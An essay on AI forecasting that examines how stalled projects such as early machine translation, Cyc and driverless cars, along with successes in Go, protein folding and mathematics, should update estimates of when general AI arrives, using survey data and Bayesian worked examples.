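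More money would have bought more rules, but a person would still have had to write each one or supervise the tools that did. The lack of learning was a limit of Lenat's method, and a larger budget could have hidden it only for a while.

### How long the pessimists were right

Hand-written rules did not produce good general translation or a program with common sense, so the people who doubted those methods were right. Some went further and doubted that machines would ever translate well, and it took a long time to find out that they were wrong.

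| Event | Years after ALPAC |
|---|---|
| IBM's program translates about half of a small test acceptably (1990) | 24 |
| Google offers free statistical translation (2006) | 40 |
| Google switches to neural networks (2016) | 50 |
| WMT's organisers call for an end to easy tests (2025) | 59 |

A forecaster in 1966 would have been right to expect little from machine translation over the next 20 years. In 1986 machines were translating weather forecasts and producing rough drafts for human editors. But it would have been badly mistaken to expect equally little by 2016.

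The Cyc case is less settled, since people still disagree about how much common sense language models have. Lenat had hoped Cyc would be ready to read by 1994. About 28 years later, language models began to answer most everyday questions of the kind Pratt took to Austin. Lenat thought a program had to be given common sense before it could learn much from text, but language models acquired theirs by reading, without being given any first.

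Continued funding for hand-written translation rules after 1966 would probably not have brought good machine translation much sooner, because the method that worked needed faster computers and large amounts of digital text. A forecaster at the time could still have noticed that Weaver's memorandum had proposed a different method 17 years earlier, and that computers were improving rapidly, as Yngve had pointed out. Those were reasons to doubt that good machine translation was impossible, though they didn't show when it would arrive.

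## Which stalls we hear about, and how far they should move a forecast

Machine translation and Cyc are well known partly because they stalled. Anyone who learns about AI from its famous disappointments sees a non-random sample, and statisticians call the resulting distortion a selection effect.

Suppose 20 large AI projects are under way, and each has a 30% chance of missing its target by years if general AI is near and a 60% chance if it is far off. A forecaster who picks one project in advance and then sees it miss should double the odds that general AI is far off. But the chance that at least one of the 20 will miss is over 99.9% even if general AI is near, so a forecaster who hears of a project only because it stalled has learned almost nothing about how near general AI is. Driverless cars are better evidence, because many people were watching them before they ran late.

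### Why famous projects are often late ones

Bidders at an auction for an oil field do not know how much oil it holds, and the winner tends to be whoever overestimated it most. Economists call this the winner's curse. Something similar happens when investors choose between research teams. Suppose a driverless car will take ten years to develop, and ten teams make honest estimates that scatter around ten years with a standard deviation of three. The shortest estimate will, on average, be about 5.4 years. If an investor backs that team, the project will probably run more than four years late, even though the teams' average estimate was correct. Investors also look at skill and cost, so the real effect is smaller.

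AI's successes are easier to forget than its stalls. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. In the 1990s, banks began using neural networks to read the handwritten amounts on cheques, and few people now list that among AI's achievements.

Judging progress only from unsolved tasks can also mislead. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged rapid progress on Go, StarCraft and protein structure, but judged how fast algorithms were improving from four tasks that remained unsolved. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each easy task has a 20% chance of being solved each year, and each hard task has a 2% chance. After ten years, about 46 tasks will remain, 41 of them hard. The average chance of solving a remaining task is then about 4% a year, compared with 11% for the original list. Someone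 who studied only the remaining tasks would badly underestimate how quickly AI had been advancing. However, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were asking when AI would do nearly all tasks, and for that question the tasks that take longest to solve matter most.

Their essay also includes a table of 31 dated predictions about self-driving cars, made between 1940 and 2023. They grade 27 as overoptimistic and four as unknown. Eight of the 31 come from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, including all six made from 2018 onwards. In this table, only Musk went on promising self-driving cars within a year or so, though a reader could easily attribute those promises to the whole industry.

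Without Musk's rows, 20 of the remaining 23 predictions are overoptimistic, the same 87% as with them. So counting him eight times exaggerates how long the optimism lasted, but not how common it was. Fourteen of the 23 date from 2014 to 2017, mostly from companies that made cars or car parts and could read one another's announcements.

In 2016, the chief executives of Ford, BMW and Lyft all named 2021 as the year for self-driving cars. Researchers, who had less to sell, were more cautious. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents, surveyed in May and June 2016, gave AI an even chance of driving a truck better and more cheaply than a person by 2027.

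AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true. The other four, including Hinton's about radiologists, had overestimated AI's progress. Prominent pessimists have also been wrong. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checks the predictions of a widely cited critic who called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026.

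### Projects that beat their forecasts

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a machine might need ten more years to beat a top professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in March 2016.

Biologists had tried for about 50 years to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Janet Thornton, a leader in the field, had begun to think nobody would manage it in her lifetime. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem for single proteins in 2020. Researchers have since used it to predict more than 200 million structures, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

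The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured an upper limit on how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models, a general-purpose one not built for mathematics, had found arrangements that exceed this limit, using tools from a distant branch of number theory. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) recounts that nine mathematicians published a paper verifying the proof the same day. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's most prestigious journal.

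That September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The news broke while three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were preparing a questionnaire about AI, as they mention in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026).

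Argo, Cruise, AlphaGo and AlphaFold were all well funded. A tally that includes Argo and Cruise but leaves out AlphaGo and AlphaFold will make AI progress look slower than it has been.

### What researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts has repeated the 2016 survey several times, which allows a fairer comparison because participants answered a fixed list of questions before anyone knew which projects would stall. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. The table gives the year by which participants thought each task had a 50% chance of being feasible for a leading laboratory.

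| Task | Survey | Even odds by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play new Angry Birds levels better than the best people | 2016 | 2019 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2020 | A program beat top professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2016 | 2022 | DeepMind's program outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but not the very best |
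| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2016 | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do it in 2021 |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2016 | 2026 | GPT-4 could do it in 2023 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2016 | 2028 | A robot held a faster pace for a half-marathon in April 2026 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | Late 2025 |
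| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2016 | 2059 | First such result in May 2026, hundreds of solved problems by October |
| The same | 2023 | 2045 | The same |
| Solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | 2023 | 2050 | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

The researchers were wrong in both directions, but their largest errors came from expecting too little. Their forecasts for mathematics were decades too late, and they expected too much in games and in handling objects. The theorem task is not quite complete, because its full wording also required AI to choose which theorems to prove. The StarCraft row has the same problem as stalled projects, because DeepMind moved on after 2019 and nobody knows whether its program could have beaten the best players with another year's work.

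Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts after six and a half years. The researchers had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be done by then, and Levermore judged that ten were. Progress was faster than forecast in text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

Levermore used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse, at 0.29, if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, and it would also have been worse if they had expected everything 1.5 times later. But giving every task a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored 0.21 as well. The researchers were good at judging the overall pace of AI, which is what a forecast of general AI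 needs, but less good at judging which tasks would come first.

Their forecasts of general AI moved in both directions. The surveys asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When researchers from the 2016 survey answered again in 2019, the date by which they gave this a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076, although respondents that year expected many individual tasks sooner, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Car companies had missed several targets by then, but the survey cannot show whether that influenced anyone. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched between the two.

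The wording of the question affected forecasts at least as much as the news did. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of automating every task answered, on average, 17 years away. Those asked for probabilities in fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. Researchers asked about automating every occupation, instead of every task, gave 2116. Forecasts that depend this much on phrasing are too imprecise to show the effect of a single stalled project.

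### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and a reader would have done well to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

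Todd's forecasts were more optimistic than most, and several were still far too low. He expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year earlier. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for this was about 2054.

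Forecasts of FrontierMath scores were similarly low. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which experts saw a 50% chance of a 75% score by 2030, and the leading models passed 75% in 2026.

Todd blames two mistakes for his errors. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly fall back to the older trend. He also treated a benchmark rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%, when it is a doubling and should be compared with a rise from 10% to 20%.

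Some people expected AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superhuman during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described. They raised this to about 75% in July. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd thinks his own revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, may be too high.

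Todd's results also have a selection effect. Scoring forecasts after 18 months requires questions that settle within 18 months, and benchmarks suit this because a computer can mark the answers. AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can mark. The cautious forecasters did fine on slower questions. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there has not been one.

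### One missed target in numbers

Suppose a forecaster in 2016 gives general AI a 40% chance of arriving by some chosen date. The forecaster also thinks a well-known driving target has a 75% chance of being missed if general AI is coming by then, and a 90% chance if it is not. When the companies miss the target, Bayes' rule gives:

new chance = (0.40 × 0.75) ÷ (0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.90) = 0.30 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 36%

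The miss therefore lowers the forecast by four percentage points. These inputs are only illustrative, so it is worth seeing which of them matter.

| Starting chance of general AI | Chance of a miss if it is coming | Chance of a miss if it is not | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 90% | 36% |
| 40% | 75% | 100% | 33% |
| 40% | 90% | 95% | 39% |
| 40% | 50% | 90% | 27% |
| 40% | 20% | 90% | 13% |
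| 80% | 75% | 90% | 77% |
| 10% | 75% | 90% | 8% |

Even if cars were certain to miss their deadline in a world without general AI, the result would fall only to 33%. A large update comes from the second column, and requires the forecaster to believe that cars would almost certainly have arrived on time if general AI were on its way. That belief is hard to defend because optimistic teams attract the money and learning to handle rare events takes years.

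A large change to a forecast because of a stalled project is more reasonable when the forecast date is close. Someone who predicted in 2021 that general AI would arrive by 2023 should have been very surprised that cars still could not drive themselves across most cities. The same fact matters much less for a forecast of 2045.

Successes should also move a forecast. Suppose AI then solves a famous mathematical problem decades early, and the forecaster thinks this is twice as likely if general AI is coming as if it is not. The forecaster's estimate of the chance that it is coming rises from 36% to 53%. If the forecaster thinks the success is only 1.2 times as likely, the estimate returns to 40%, because the two pieces of news cancel out.

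### Ten stalls with one cause

The miss was 1.2 times as likely if general AI was not coming (90 ÷ 75). A forecaster who treats stalled projects as independent can easily become too confident. Ten such stalls would multiply the odds against general AI by about 6.2 (1.2¹⁰), lowering its chance from 40% to about 10%.

Now suppose that one obstacle, such as learning methods that cope badly with rare events, is enough to make all ten projects miss. It has a 70% chance of existing if general AI is coming and an 88% chance if it is not. Without the obstacle, each project still has a one in six chance of missing for reasons of its own. Any single project then misses 75% of the time in one world and 90% in the other, exactly as before:

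0.70 + 0.30 × 1/6 = 0.75

0.88 + 0.12 × 1/6 = 0.90

But all ten projects now miss about 70% of the time if general AI is coming and 88% of the time if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.26 instead of 6.2, and the chance of general AI falls to 35%. The first stall lowered it to 36%. The other nine lower it by only about one more point because, after the first miss, the forecaster already suspects the obstacle and expects the rest to miss too.

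Real cases fall between these two extremes. Uber, Lyft, Argo and Cruise worked on the same task in the same years with similar methods, so their withdrawals should count as little more than one piece of evidence. Watson for Oncology, Cyc and the early translation programs depended on people entering knowledge by hand. Robot hands have a separate problem with touch. If ten stalls came from three unrelated causes like these, and the numbers above applied to each cause, the chance of general AI would fall to about 25%.

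Recent successes are not independent evidence either. The systems that did well on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro and disproved Erdős's conjecture were large language models trained partly on problems with checkable answers. Counting them as three separate reasons to expect general AI soon overstates the case for it, just as counting related stalls separately overstates the case against it.

### The case for a larger shift

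Sceptics can reply that new technology is usually late, and that a forecaster who lowers an estimate because driverless cars were delayed started with one that was too high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention hydrogen cars, drone delivery, flying cars and moon bases. They also checked the novelist Arthur C. Clarke's 1960s table of future inventions. By 2020 nobody had the fusion power, weather control or colony on another planet that he had forecast. They count four of his forecasts as roughly right, though two of those came far behind schedule. Even Clarke, an optimist, put superhuman AI around 2080.

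The record of late inventions is a good argument for a low starting chance but a poor one for a large update, because it makes a missed date likely whether or not general AI is coming. A forecaster who had ignored that record should lower the starting figure once, not again for each new example. The record also consists of disappointments that people remember, so it tends to leave out forecasts that came true. In June 2020, for example, Allyn-Feuer called it an odds-on bet that new kinds of vaccine would prove highly effective against COVID-19 and be in wide use that year, and they were.

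Another reply is that people inside a field know about obstacles they cannot easily put into words. Paul Christiano accepts that this was true of driverless taxis, on which he lost a bet. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the subject, and he now thinks the experts' doubts contained a lot of information that their arguments did not.

Inside knowledge has a mixed record, though. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued in 2023 that nobody was better placed to judge self-driving than the companies and their investors, many of whom were giving up. They noted that the value of self-driving start-ups had fallen 81% in two years, and that investors valued Waymo at only $30 billion and Cruise at $21 billion. Investors turned out to be too pessimistic about Waymo, which was worth $126 billion by February 2026, and too optimistic about Cruise, whose taxis General Motors stopped funding in 2024.

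Insiders can also mislead by being too optimistic. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) scored a year of personal predictions about AI and got a Brier score of 0.22. Brundage did worse when relying on a few bullish experts or a feeling that a subject was "hot", and better when there was a numerical trend to extend. Experts probably know most about the obstacles to their present method. They have less reason to know when a different method will arrive, as the AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics suggest.

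Christiano concluded only that he should put a little more trust in sceptical starting points. He thought his other AI forecasts over those seven years had missed about equally often in each direction.

By a rough calculation, one failed project should move a forecast by only a few points. Suppose a forecaster thinks their estimates for ambitious technology are equally likely to be right on average or 20 points too high, and so subtracts 10 points from each. They initially estimate a project's chance of success at 50%, and it fails. Failure had a 50% chance if their estimates were sound and a 70% chance if they were inflated, so the chance that they are inflated rises from 50% to 58%. The forecaster should now subtract just under 12 points from the next estimate. If the suspected error had been 40 points, one failure would have increased the correction by about six points. A forecaster who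 gave ten unrelated projects a 50% chance and saw them all fail should make a much larger correction.
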